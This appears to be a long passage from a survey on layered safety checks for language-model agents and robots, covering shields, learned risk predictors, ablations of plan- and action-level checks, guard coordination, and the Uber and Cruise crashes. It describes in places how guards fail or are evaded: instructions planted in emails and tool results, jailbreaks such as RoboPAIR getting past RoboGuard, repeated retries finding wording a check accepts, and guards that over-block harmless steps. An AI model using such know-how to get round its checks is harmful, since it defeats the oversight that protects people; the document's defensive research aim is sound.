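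Data flows fall outside Schneider's class for a different reason. A reply reveals the watchlist note if the agent would have written something else had the note been different, and a single run can't show that. Labels are used to apply a stricter test, whether the reply drew on the note at all, which can be checked in one run. CaMeL can therefore also refuse a reply that drew on the note but reveals nothing about it.

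The theory also assumes that stopping is harmless. This is usually true for a program, but a robot that freezes while holding a hot tray is still holding it, so the hazard remains.

### Shields that keep a way out

A shield blocks any action that would leave the agent without a safe way to continue. It sits between the agent and its environment, and *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that it can replace an unsafe action with one that satisfies the specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, showed how to build shields automatically from temporal logic rules and a simplified model of the environment.

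The construction treats the environment as an opponent. Let W₀ be the set of states in which the agent has broken no rule. From each set W_k, compute a smaller one:

W_{k+1} is the set of states s in W_k from which, for every event e the environment may produce, the agent has some response a that leads to a state in W_k.

The calculation stops when a round removes no states. The agent can obey the rules forever from any state in the final set W, whatever happens. The shield allows a response only if it leads to a state in W. The safe set of a barrier function applies the same idea to continuous motion.

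The shop from the earlier example must refund dangerous goods on the day a customer reports them but may pay out at most 500 euros a day. Suppose that nothing in the shop costs more than 100 euros and that at most one such report arrives per day. W₀ contains every state in which the agent has paid out at most 500 euros that day. The first round removes the states in which it has paid more than 400 and no report has arrived yet, because a report on a 100-euro item would force it to break one of the two rules. The second round removes nothing, since the agent can always decline to make a goodwill payment.

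Now suppose the agent has paid out 380 euros and proposes a goodwill payment of 50. A check on the limit allows it, because 430 is less than 500. Agent-C's solver would also allow it, because it checks whether *some* continuation obeys the rules, and one does if no customer reports anything. The shield blocks the payment because it requires a safe response to *every* event in the model, so it keeps 100 euros in reserve until a report has arrived or the day is over.

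Both the protection and the reserve it requires depend on that model. If two reports can arrive on one day, the reserve has to be 200 euros. If any number can arrive, the calculation removes every state, including the one at the start of the day. This proves that no agent can guarantee both rules, so the shop has to change one of them.

In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, learning agents with shields performed at least as well as those without, and in most cases learned better. The researchers say the main downside of their approach is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe when. The calculation also has to cover every combination of facts in the agent's record, so it is slow when there are many rules.

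### Learning to predict trouble

Nobody has a complete model of what customers, web pages and other programs might do to a language-model agent. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to estimate the risk. The network summarises the run so far in a fixed number of values, which it updates at each step. Before an action runs, the network predicts how this summary will change and derives two scores from the prediction.

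DreamGuard uses two scores. One estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the other estimates whether the run is drifting towards a hazard. To train the second, Lin and colleagues gave the hazardous step a label of 1 and the steps leading up to it lower values the further they were from it. DreamGuard blocks an action if the first score is high, and puts it on hold if the two scores together, smoothed over recent steps, pass a lower threshold. A check takes about 25 milliseconds.

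| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (used for training) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

Lin and colleagues kept the runs behind the SafetyDrift figures out of the training data, but those runs resemble the ones the network was trained on. They also set the thresholds using safe runs from SafetyDrift, which partly explains the low rate of false alarms there. On the other benchmarks, the network missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs.

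How early DreamGuard can warn varies just as much. On SafetyDrift, where risk builds up gradually, it intervened before the hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average between three and four steps early. It did so in 34.8% of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security, where some hazards may give no earlier sign.

Even a guard that works by prediction depends on memory. Removing the part of the network that carries information from step to step raised false alarms on ASSE-Security from 9.8% to 73.7%. But nobody can specify what the network's learned summary of earlier steps must contain. It may lose the total amount refunded after ten steps, whereas a counter would still hold the exact total after a thousand.

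In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the utility score, the best combination among the guards that Lin and colleagues compared. In ordinary use, a larger share of its alarms would be false, because attacks are rarer there than in a benchmark. If 10 of 1,000 runs were unsafe and the ASSE-Security rates applied, DreamGuard would catch about 8 of the 10 and stop about 97 of the 990 safe runs, so about 12 of every 13 alarms would be false.

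## What happens to safety when checks are added to or removed from a level?

Lin and colleagues ran an ablation on DreamGuard by removing the memory from its network. In an ablation, researchers remove or add one part of a system and measure what changes. They can use the same method to measure what a check at one level of a plan contributes, as long as the rest of the agent stays the same.

### Adding checks from the top down

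*SafeMind* has the most direct test of this kind on household agents. Its benchmark contains 5,558 samples, each of which pairs an image of a scene with an instruction. They cover four kinds of task:

- *Hazardous instructions* (2,810 samples), such as pouring hot water near a dog. Half are harmless instructions for the same scenes.
- *Hazardous scenes* (1,500 samples), where a harmless instruction becomes dangerous, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. Half show the same instruction in a safe scene.
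- *Ordering* (498 samples), where the agent has to find a safe order for several subtasks.
- *Explicit requirements* (750 samples), where the instruction states a constraint, such as a time limit.

The agent uses GPT-4o both as a planner, which writes an abstract plan, and as an executor, which turns the plan into a list of low-level actions. A judge based on GPT-4 checks whether the list breaks the constraint, but no robot or simulator carries out the actions.

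The researchers added three checks in turn. The task check searches a library of 300 written safety rules for those that resemble the instruction and passes the relevant ones to the planner. The plan check repeats the search for each combination of a plan step and something visible in the scene, and if it finds a relevant rule, the planner revises the plan. The action check reads the finished list of actions and sends it back if it breaks a rule. Only the action check can reject anything, since the other two just give advice.

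The table shows the share of cases in which the agent broke no constraint.

| Checks in use | Hazardous instructions | Hazardous scenes | Ordering | Explicit requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Task | 42.4% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Task and plan | 56.9% | 72.6% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Task, plan and action | 58.1% | 72.8% | 78.5% | 92.5% |

For hazardous instructions, the task and plan checks account for 38.3 of the 39.5 points gained. For explicit requirements, the action check accounts for 14.0 of the 14.9 points. The agent completed about 87% of the harmless instructions both with no checks and with all three, so it did not become safer by refusing everything. In the hazardous scenes, the full system avoided the danger in 72.8% of cases and also finished the task in 59.9%.

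The action check receives the whole list of actions before any of them runs, so it can count the steps between turning on the stove and adding the oil. Its success therefore supports checking a detailed sequence of actions, but not checking each action on its own.

### Level, library or order of testing

The columns differ partly because the researchers left explicit requirements out of the rule library, since a time limit for one task rarely applies to another. The task and plan checks search that library, so they could do little at any level for tasks with explicit requirements.

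Changing the rule library also affected safety more than adding the plan check, which had raised it by 14.5 points. With all three checks in place, the agent was safe on 58.6% of hazardous instructions when its 300 rules were drawn from such instructions, and on 32.4% when they were drawn from ordering tasks. The evaluation excluded the tasks used to build the library, but the rules still came from the same benchmark, so they probably fit its hazards better than they would fit those of a real kitchen.

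Some of the action check's gain only makes up for a loss caused by splitting the agent into a planner and an executor. GPT-4o as a single agent met 89.7% of the explicit requirements. The split agent met 77.6% with no checks and 92.5% with the action check. On hazardous instructions, however, splitting the agent raised the safety rate from 10.3% to 18.6%.

The researchers added the checks only from the top down, so their results don't show how well the plan or action check would work alone. The task check is credited with every hazard that both it and a later check would have caught. In one example, the instruction is to put a heavy vase on a table where a cat is lying. The task check does not receive the image, but it finds a general rule about placing heavy objects safely, and that rule is enough to make the planner avoid the cat. The plan check is meant for this kind of hazard and might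 have caught it alone.

Figures in *CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) show how much the order can matter. The system runs three checks on a simulated warehouse robot's reasoning and proposed actions. A structural check looks for gaps and circular steps in the reasoning, a physical check tests the action against limits such as the distance to workers, and a consistency check samples five lines of reasoning and compares the resulting actions. These checks all concern one proposed action, so they aren't levels of a plan hierarchy, but Temel tested every combination of them.

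| Checks in use | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| Structural | 14.5% |
| Physical | 9.3% |
| Consistency | 11.2% |
| Structural and physical | 12.7% |
| Structural and consistency | 9.2% |
| Physical and consistency | 5.8% |
| All three | 2.4% |

The physical check reduces unsafe outputs by 9.0 points when added first, 1.8 when added to the structural check alone, and 6.8 when added last. It is the most useful of the three by itself, but removing the consistency check from the full system does the most harm. Oddly, the structural and physical checks together let through more unsafe outputs than the physical check alone. Temel does not explain this, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

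In SafeMind, adding the action check to the other two checks gained only 0.2 points (one or two scenes) on hazardous scenes. The action check might still help a great deal in a robot that had no other checks.

*LabGuard* (2026), a system that turns written laboratory rules into checks for robots, tests each check alone. The researchers gave a robot a weak policy for pouring liquids so that it would often act unsafely. Of the single checks, a filter on the robot's motions helped most, raising the success rate from 10% to 30% and lowering the violation rate from 2.8 to 0.9. The full system, which also checks the plan and the state of the chemicals, had a success rate of 40% and a violation rate of 0.6. However, each check enforces different rules, and testing a weak policy on a pouring task favours the motion filter. The check on the chemicals would have had the advantage if the robot had poured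 skilfully into the wrong beaker.

### Why time limits are hardest

*SafeMind* also includes results for five other agents built on GPT-4o, which differ in how they divide up a task. It splits the explicit requirements into the three types of constraint.

| Agent | How it plans | Condition that must always hold | Order | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | reasons before each action | 82.8% | 84.4% | 78.8% |
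| ProgPrompt | writes the actions as a program | 62.4% | 64.4% | 50.0% |
| LLM-Planner | separate planner and executor | 84.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Plan-and-Act | separate planner and executor | 89.6% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| MLDT | splits goals, then tasks, then actions | 48.0% | 44.4% | 20.4% |
| SafeMind's agent | planner, executor and three checks | 95.6% | 98.0% | 84.0% |

Every agent did worst on time limits, and MLDT, which decomposes tasks the most, met only about one in five of them. The researchers attribute this to language models often miscounting steps and to the planner working in coarser steps than the executor. For example, a plan might list "turn on the stove" and "pour in the oil" as consecutive steps. If the executor has to walk to a cupboard, find the oil, pick it up and walk back in between, it pours the oil five actions after the stove comes on, which breaks a limit of two.

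The mismatch can't be the whole explanation. ProgPrompt has no separate planner, but it did 12 points worse on time limits than on conditions that must always hold. MLDT did badly on every type of constraint. On the ordering tasks, it completed 95.7% of cases but was safe in only 15.1%. It plans each subgoal independently, so its subplans can overlap or conflict. These agents also differ in their prompts and examples, so isolating the effect of decomposition would require varying the number of levels within one agent.

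### Safety in a learned hierarchy

An ablation in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, comes closer to testing one constraint at different levels. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, an agent with two learned policies. In the paper's maze task, the high-level policy picks a subgoal every 20 steps, and the low-level policy moves the robot's joints at every step to reach that subgoal.

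The robot has eight joints and walks through a C-shaped maze. Each step it spends too close to a wall counts as one violation. An attempt lasts up to 500 steps, and the expected number of violations per attempt must not exceed 25, or about 5% of the steps in a full-length attempt. This limit is looser than the constraints in earlier sections, most of which allow no violations.

From experience, ITES trains a cost model that estimates the probability that a position is safe. The high-level policy learns to minimise

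−(expected reward) + β₁ × (penalty for subgoals that are too far away) − β₂ × (probability that the subgoal is safe) + λ × (expected future cost).

The last term is included because a safe subgoal can lie behind an obstacle. After each update, λ becomes max(0, λ + expected cost − 25), so the term's weight rises when the expected cost is over the limit of 25 and falls when it is under.

The low-level policy learns from rollouts imagined by a world model, which predicts how the robot's state will change after each action. ITES starts from a real state, runs the low-level policy in the world model for a random number of steps between 1 and 19, and uses the cost model to rate the final state. The policy learns to make these final states safe while still reaching the subgoal. Rating every imagined state made training less stable. Rating one random state gives the right average over the rollout,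 but that average can hide a brief danger. If 18 of the 19 possible states are safe and one is certain to be unsafe, the average safety is still about 95%.

Both mechanisms shape the policies during training but don't block actions when the robot runs, so the experiment measures how well each level learns a constraint.

ITES reached the end of the maze in 88% of attempts, with a reported average cost of 15.2 ± 17.3, under the limit of 25. Several single-policy methods also stayed under the limit, but their robots barely moved and never reached the goal. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, some ITES runs must have exceeded the limit, because costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't vary that much.

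Gorbov and colleagues ran an ablation that removed safety from one level at a time. They plot the results over five training runs with different random seeds but give no table of rates. Enforcing safety in the choice of subgoals lowered the cost substantially. Adding it to the low-level policy lowered the cost further and made it vary less between runs. Without low-level safety, the robot sometimes entered the danger zone on its way to a safe subgoal. SafeStage found the same gap in learned robot policies.

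The comparison depends on the weight given to safety at each level. That weight was 800 in the high-level objective and 6 in the low-level one, and other values could change how much each level contributes. The two objectives have different scales, so the weights don't show which level had the stronger penalty.

In a simpler navigation task, Gorbov and colleagues removed the high-level policy but kept the imagined rollouts, and the agent became less safe. The rollouts covered only 10 steps, and the world model's predictions became unreliable in longer ones. With a high-level policy, 10 steps are enough because the next subgoal is never more than 10 steps away. Good subgoals are therefore safe themselves and also make the low-level check more effective.

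### Removing the filter or the planner

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) tested a filter on motor commands in a group of simulated agents driving towards their goals. The agents started with no safety mechanism. Adding a safe low-level controller raised the safety rate above 96% in every setting, but the agents often got stuck or took poor routes. Adding learned subgoals at the high level gave the highest rates of both safety and success. In this system, safety came mostly from the low level, and the high level was needed mainly to finish the task.

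*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated traffic. Agents succeeded less often when they chose their high-level skills at random. They also succeeded less often when the low-level policy randomly ignored the road boundaries half the time, and this drop was largest where the agents' paths crossed.

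Removing a safety filter to measure its effect can mislead if the policy was trained with it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a simulated quadrotor flying a loop. When the researchers trained a policy with a filter and then removed it, the policy had not learned the constraint, because the filter had always corrected its commands. When they trained a policy without the filter and added it only for the flight, every flight was safe, but the policy had not learned to fly well within the filter's limits. Because a policy can come to depend on the filter it trained with, removing that filter overstates how unsafe the robot would be if it had never had one.

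### Rules fixed at planning time

For software agents, *DRIFT* (2025) compares rules fixed at planning time with rules that change as the agent works. Its planner uses the user's request to write constraints on the tools and their arguments before the agent reads any outside data. A validator can adjust those constraints during the run. An isolator removes text from the agent's memory if it conflicts with the request.

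| Parts in use | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| Isolator | 61.5% | 9.0% |

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, adding the validator let the agent complete 15 more tasks in every hundred. It also increased the number of successful attacks, because the validator relaxes rules that turn out to be too strict. So adding a component at a lower level doesn't always make an agent safer, even when the component is part of a defence.

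*SafePred* (2026), a guard for agents that operate a computer, shows the same tension between safety and usefulness. The guard predicts the risks of an action and gives the agent guidance about those risks and about its plan. Without the risk guidance, the agent complied with the rules in 100% of tasks with long-term risks, compared with 99.0% for the full system, but its success rate fell from 35.0% to 15.9%. Measuring compliance alone would therefore miss the benefit of the risk guidance. Without the plan guidance, compliance fell to 93.2% and success to 20.5%.

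### Guards trained on trajectories and on steps

Some guards are language models trained to recognise unsafe behaviour. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, found that a guard that judges completed runs well can fail badly when used to check each tool call before it executes.

The comparison of guards covers three benchmarks of whole trajectories and two of single steps. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe cases a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

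| Guard | What it learned to judge | F1, trajectories | F1, steps | Accuracy, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no guard training | 63.3 | 69.2 | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG | trajectories | 77.8 | 61.1 | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | steps | 58.4 | 79.9 | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | both | 83.3 | 84.1 | 84.8% |

AgentDoG is a version of Qwen3-4B trained as a guard. The training made it much better at judging whole trajectories but worse at judging individual steps, where its accuracy fell to little better than chance because it over-blocked. In a separate analysis, AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones, while Qwen3-4B without the guard training recognised 22.2% of unsafe cases and 98.9% of safe ones.

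One likely reason is that a trajectory can contain a danger even when the current step is safe. If the refund agent reads an email with a planted instruction and ignores it, its next call may be an ordinary order lookup. A guard that has learned to associate planted instructions with unsafe runs may block the lookup anyway.

Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard's training data from sets of examples that begin with the same steps and diverge at a risky one. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. Other examples use the same tools harmlessly, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

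Adding step labels for unfinished runs also raised average accuracy on the trajectory benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%, with the same number of training examples. AgentDoG's weakness therefore comes from its training, not from an unavoidable trade-off between the two tasks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, StepGuard cut the agent's score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%.

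### What else changes with the level

Comparing two existing guards that act at different levels may not isolate the effect of the level, because the guards can differ in other ways. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares such guards for household robots under attack. It credits one guard, RoboSafe, with stopping attacks that leave no sign at earlier stages, because RoboSafe checks every low-level action against the state of the simulator just before the action runs. But RoboSafe also has different rules from the guards that act earlier, and the simulator gives it exact information that cameras could not. Its advantage might come from the level at which it checks, its rules, or the simulator's information.

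In the same benchmark, RoboGuard's failure rate depends on whether missed detections or harm is counted. Attacks got past RoboGuard's detection in 82.1% of cases but caused the intended harm in only 23.9%, which the researchers attribute to RoboGuard's replanning.

How a system responds to a violation can matter as much as where the guard detects it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, put the same guard model, TS-Guard, into two systems that both check an action before it runs. The older system gives the agent a generic hint to try something safer, and the newer one gives it specific feedback. With Kimi-2.5 as the agent and attacks planted in tool results, the agent completed 10.1% of its tasks in the older system and 30.6% in the newer one, while successful attacks rose from 2.9% to 4.4%. If researchers moved a check to another level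 and also changed the response, they could mistake the effect of the new response for an effect of the level.

None of these experiments enforces the same constraint in the same agent at each of the three levels separately (the abstract plan, the subgoals and the low-level actions). Gorbov and colleagues come closest, but they test only two levels and use penalties during training instead of checks that can stop the robot. *SafeMind* tests four of the eight possible on/off combinations of its three checks, and it uses a different kind of check at each level.

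The soup robot could be used for a cleaner test. "Fill the pot before heating it" can be a rule about the order of steps in the plan, a condition on the subgoal "pot on stove, filled", or a guard on the command that turns on the burner. An experimenter could run all eight combinations of these three checks, each on or off, with the same planner, sensors and response to a violation. The faults would have to arise at every level, including plans in the wrong order, executors that skip a step and pots that leak on the way to the stove, because if every fault were a bad plan, the check on the plan would look sufficient. Even then, the result would apply only to constraints that can be expressed at every level, and a minimum distance between the pot and a child cannot.

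## How should checks at several levels be connected, and how do they interfere?

Suppose a household robot uses a language model to check its plans and a safety filter to check its motor commands. The language model approves a plan to carry a hot pan to the counter. When the robot is halfway there, a child walks in and the filter stops the arm. Some component now has to decide, while the robot is holding the pan, whether it should wait, take another route or give up the task.

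### Two gates, and the alternatives

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single level can keep a robot that uses a foundation model safe. A motion filter can't recognize that handing someone a knife blade first is dangerous, and a model that can recognize this is too slow to prevent a collision. The paper therefore proposes two gates. A decision gate checks each plan and, if the plan is bad, either sends it back or asks the user what they meant. An action gate checks every motor command and changes it if necessary. No command can bypass the action gate, even if the decision gate has approved the plan.

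Other researchers would train safety into the model itself, for example by rewarding responses that people judge to be safe. The main advantage is that training can influence behaviour in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. It also adds no delay and leaves fewer bad plans for a gate to reject, as in the SLoSa experiments.

Ramnauth and colleagues reply that training provides only statistical assurance, because the training examples cover a tiny part of what a model may encounter. Trained models also tend to refuse harmless requests. Kim, Chen and colleagues add that when a trained model fails, there is no further check before the motors carry out its decision.

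That reply is weaker if the decision gate is a language model. Suppose a planner proposes something unsafe in 10% of hazardous situations, and the gate misses 10% of unsafe plans. If the two fail independently, 1% of hazardous situations end with an approved unsafe plan. If the gate misses exactly the hazards that the planner misses, 10% do, the same as without a gate. Kim, Chen and colleagues want the gate to share no parameters or training objectives with the planner, but they concede that models from different companies may still have learned from the same data.

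*SafeMind* argues for concentrating safety checks on the agent's reasoning. The agent decides what to do at that stage, so unsafe behaviour is most likely to start there and spread, whereas motion control only carries out the decision. But a sound plan can still cause harm if a sensor drifts or the arm touches something unexpected. *SafeMind*'s experiments can't show how often this happens, because no robot moved in them. Even in those experiments, explicit requirements such as time limits needed a check on the low-level actions.

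A collision filter at the action gate misses dangers that come from what an object is, such as the lit candle. So the action gate is not enough on its own, even though it has the strongest proofs and every command has to pass through it.

Kim, Chen and colleagues support their proposal with scenarios instead of experiments. The scenarios show that each existing mechanism misses some hazard, but they do not prove that every robot needs two gates. A robot that repeats one task inside a fence may need only a filter, and the paper limits its claim to open environments.

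*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks both the plan and its execution. One language model writes the plan and another reviews it for hazards. Software then translates the safety constraints into control barrier functions, some for the whole task and some for a single step. If an action fails, a feedback module sends the reason to the planner.

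In tests on 40 tasks for teams of robots, a language-model judge found an average of 34.7 safety violations per task in GPT-4o's plans without the review and 18.3 with it. The judge read only the plans, so these figures don't measure what the barrier functions add. The design makes the motion filter depend on the language models. If the models omit a constraint about the child, the software has nothing to translate, and the filter won't enforce that constraint.

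### Where a rejection should go

When a check rejects an action, the robot has to stop that action, find the level where the mistake occurred, and replan from there. *SafeMind*'s action check outputs "Planner" or "Executor" to identify the level at fault, or "none" if there is no error. In an example from its prompt, the plan turns on a blender before the fruit goes in. The executor followed the plan, so the check assigns the error to the planner. If the plan has the right order but the executor misses the time limit because it turns on the stove before fetching the oil, the executor can write new actions for the same plan.

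*SafeMind* checks the original plan but doesn't repeat the check when the planner revises it. If the revised plan moves the blender next to a full sink, the only remaining check is the one on actions, which doesn't receive the image. A revised plan should go through every check that the original had to pass.

It can also be hard to tell which level is at fault. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers of failed robot runs compared the expected result of each subtask with the recorded state, examined the next three attempts at replanning, and picked the earliest error that the robot never resolved. Three reviewers independently sorted 30 failures into planning, navigation and manipulation, and were unanimous on six of the seven planning failures. People can evidently agree on such cases, but they had a record of what happened afterwards, which a robot lacks when it chooses which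 level to send a rejection to.

Sometimes the fault lies in the handover between levels. *DeepInsight II* (2026) distinguishes two causes. They need different repairs, and a new plan would fix neither. Suppose the arm can grasp the pot only if the robot's base stops within a band 3 centimetres wide. If the navigation software is set to finish anywhere within 20 centimetres, its exit condition doesn't match the arm's entry condition, and an engineer can fix the contract between them. But if the base can't move in steps smaller than 5 centimetres, it may keep jumping over the band. The robot then needs finer movements, because changing the contract won't help.

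A robot can avoid some of this diagnosis by first trying the repair that takes the least effort. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends correcting small offsets within a skill, replanning when the target has changed, and asking a person when the instruction is ambiguous. *AtomTree* (2026) sends a failed action one level up. If a household robot can't find an apple, it returns to the subgoal of finding the apple. By then its memory includes a closed cabinet, so it adds a step to open the cabinet and looks again, without changing the rest of the plan.

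Trying small repairs first works better for ordinary failures than for safety violations. If the filter stopped the arm because a child reached for the pan, the robot would keep the pan near the child while it tried five other grips. The message to the higher levels therefore has to include which constraint stopped the action, so that the robot can move away before it looks for another way to finish.

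### Retrying until a check passes

Many planners respond to a rejection by trying again. In *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (2025), the planner first repeats its random search for a motion a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, a vision-language model receives the reasons, for example that the arm cannot reach the position or that the planner found no collision-free path.

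Retrying does little harm here because the program tests each path against the same map geometry. A path that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as collision-free, according to the map, as one that passes on the first.

If a check makes random mistakes, repeated attempts make it more likely to accept an unsafe plan. Suppose a task has no safe plan, and the check accepts 5% of unsafe plans, independently each time. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, after 20 attempts, but only about 14% with a limit of three. The chance may be even higher if the planner rewrites its plan to answer each objection, since it is then searching for wording that the check accepts. RoboPAIR, the program used to attack RoboGuard, works in much the same way.

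An exact check doesn't make random mistakes, but repeated attempts can still get through a gap in its rules, like the one RoboGuard left for the carbon monoxide detector.

*SafeMind*'s procedure repeats until the action check passes, and its published algorithm sets no limit on the number of repeats. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, allows a limited number of retries for each subtask, during which the robot may look again from another angle or adjust its grip. When the retries run out, the system requests a new plan from the planner that keeps the completed steps. For safety rejections, the retry count should carry over to the new plan, because otherwise each new plan would reset the count and the total number of attempts would be unlimited.

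### Margins that add up

Each level may also add its own safety margin without accounting for the others. A robot 0.6 metres wide with 0.2 metres of clearance on each side needs 1.0 metre, so it fits through a doorway 1.2 metres wide. But if the map enlarges every obstacle, the path planner keeps its distance from the enlarged obstacles, and the motion filter adds its own margin, the combined margins may leave the robot too little room to pass.

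| Level | Margin per side | Width needed with this margin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| Path planner | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| Motion filter | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| All three | 0.7 m | 2.0 m |

The robot could get through with any one margin alone, but together the margins require 2.0 metres, so it never enters. An engineer who checks each level separately will find nothing wrong.

If all three margins allow for the same error in the robot's position, the largest is enough, and the robot just fits. If they allow for separate errors, such as a misplaced wall, a gust of wind and a late reading, all three errors could occur at once, so a worst-case guarantee needs the sum of the margins, 0.7 metres. The robot would then need better sensors or a wider door to get through.

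The same thing can happen with money. If three levels of a refund agent each hold back a fifth of the limit they receive, a daily limit of 500 euros shrinks to 256.

Kim, Chen and colleagues propose that the gates coordinate. In their version of the hot pan scenario, without coordination, a decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan and freezes the robot. When the gates coordinate, the monitor turns the danger into a zone around the child that the action gate can enforce. A radius of 0.3 metres would prevent a collision, but the zone's radius is 1.0 metre because the pan is hot. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it outside the zone. The robot slows down and puts the pan further away.

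They also suggest passing down the direction of an uncertainty as well as its size. In their example, a robot's estimate of an object's position may be off by 8 centimetres along one axis and 2 along the other. Suppose the object is a doorpost, the larger error lies along the direction of travel, and both posts have the same errors. With 0.2 metres of ordinary clearance, a robot that adds 8 centimetres on every side needs a door 1.16 metres wide. A robot that adds only the 2 centimetres of sideways error needs 1.04 metres, so it can use a door 1.1 metres wide.

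### How quickly each level can respond

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct rejection is useless if it arrives after the collision. The table uses the speeds of systems from earlier sections to show how far a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets before a rejection arrives.

| Level | Example | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract plan | SELP writes and checks a drone plan | about 6 s | 9.6 m |
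| Subgoal | Hi Robot issues a subtask | about 1 s | 1.6 m |
| Motor command | a filter updates 50 times a second | 0.02 s | 3 cm |

Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest running the gates in parallel. Until the decision gate returns a result, the action gate applies cautious limits, such as a lower speed.

Industrial robots already have protective functions that work regardless of the plan. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these robots, last revised in 2025, requires an emergency stop that a person can press and a protective stop that devices such as light curtains can trigger. In reduced-speed manual mode, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the operator holds an enabling switch. Where people share the robot's space, its designers can limit the force of any contact or have the robot monitor its distance from people and stop in time.

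The required distance depends heavily on reaction time. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. With a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, a person can walk 0.64 metres towards the robot before it stops, and the robot travels 0.25 metres, so the two must start at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for measurement errors. If a vision-language model takes two seconds to respond instead, the distance grows to 5.83 metres. A factory could hardly use such a robot near people, so the stop has to work without waiting for the model.

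These functions don't cover hazards that depend on the meaning of a task, such as pouring the wrong liquid. Kim, Park and colleagues observe that researchers tend to study industrial standards, safe control and model alignment separately, although many failures come from interactions between these layers.

### Tempe, 2018: a lower check switched off

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the driving software did.

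| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends. The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
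| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, with the car moving at 39 mph. |

Each new classification erased the record of the woman's earlier movement, so the software repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary braking. The software also braked hard only if that would prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. In both situations Uber relied on the human operator to intervene. But the car didn't alert the operator when the suppression began, and the operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

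The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during testing because its radar might interfere with Uber's. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a standard model and a dummy, the Volvo either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed.

Even without the one-second suppression, the car would still have hit the woman at well over 30 mph, by a rough calculation. Only 1.2 seconds remained, and the software could increase braking by at most 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Uber's emergency response depended on the same software that kept misclassifying her, whereas Volvo's system could detect her and brake independently. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run, and phased out the suppression.

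### San Francisco, 2023: a recovery rule that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while she was pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise and its parent company had hired the firm to examine their dealings with regulators, and the firm left questions about the cars' safety to engineers.

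The rule to pull over after a minor side impact gets a car out of traffic. In this case the collision wasn't a minor side impact, and the rule overrode a correct stop. A guard on the manoeuvre could have required positive evidence that nobody was under or next to the car. Failing to detect a pedestrian isn't enough, because sensors often can't see under a car.

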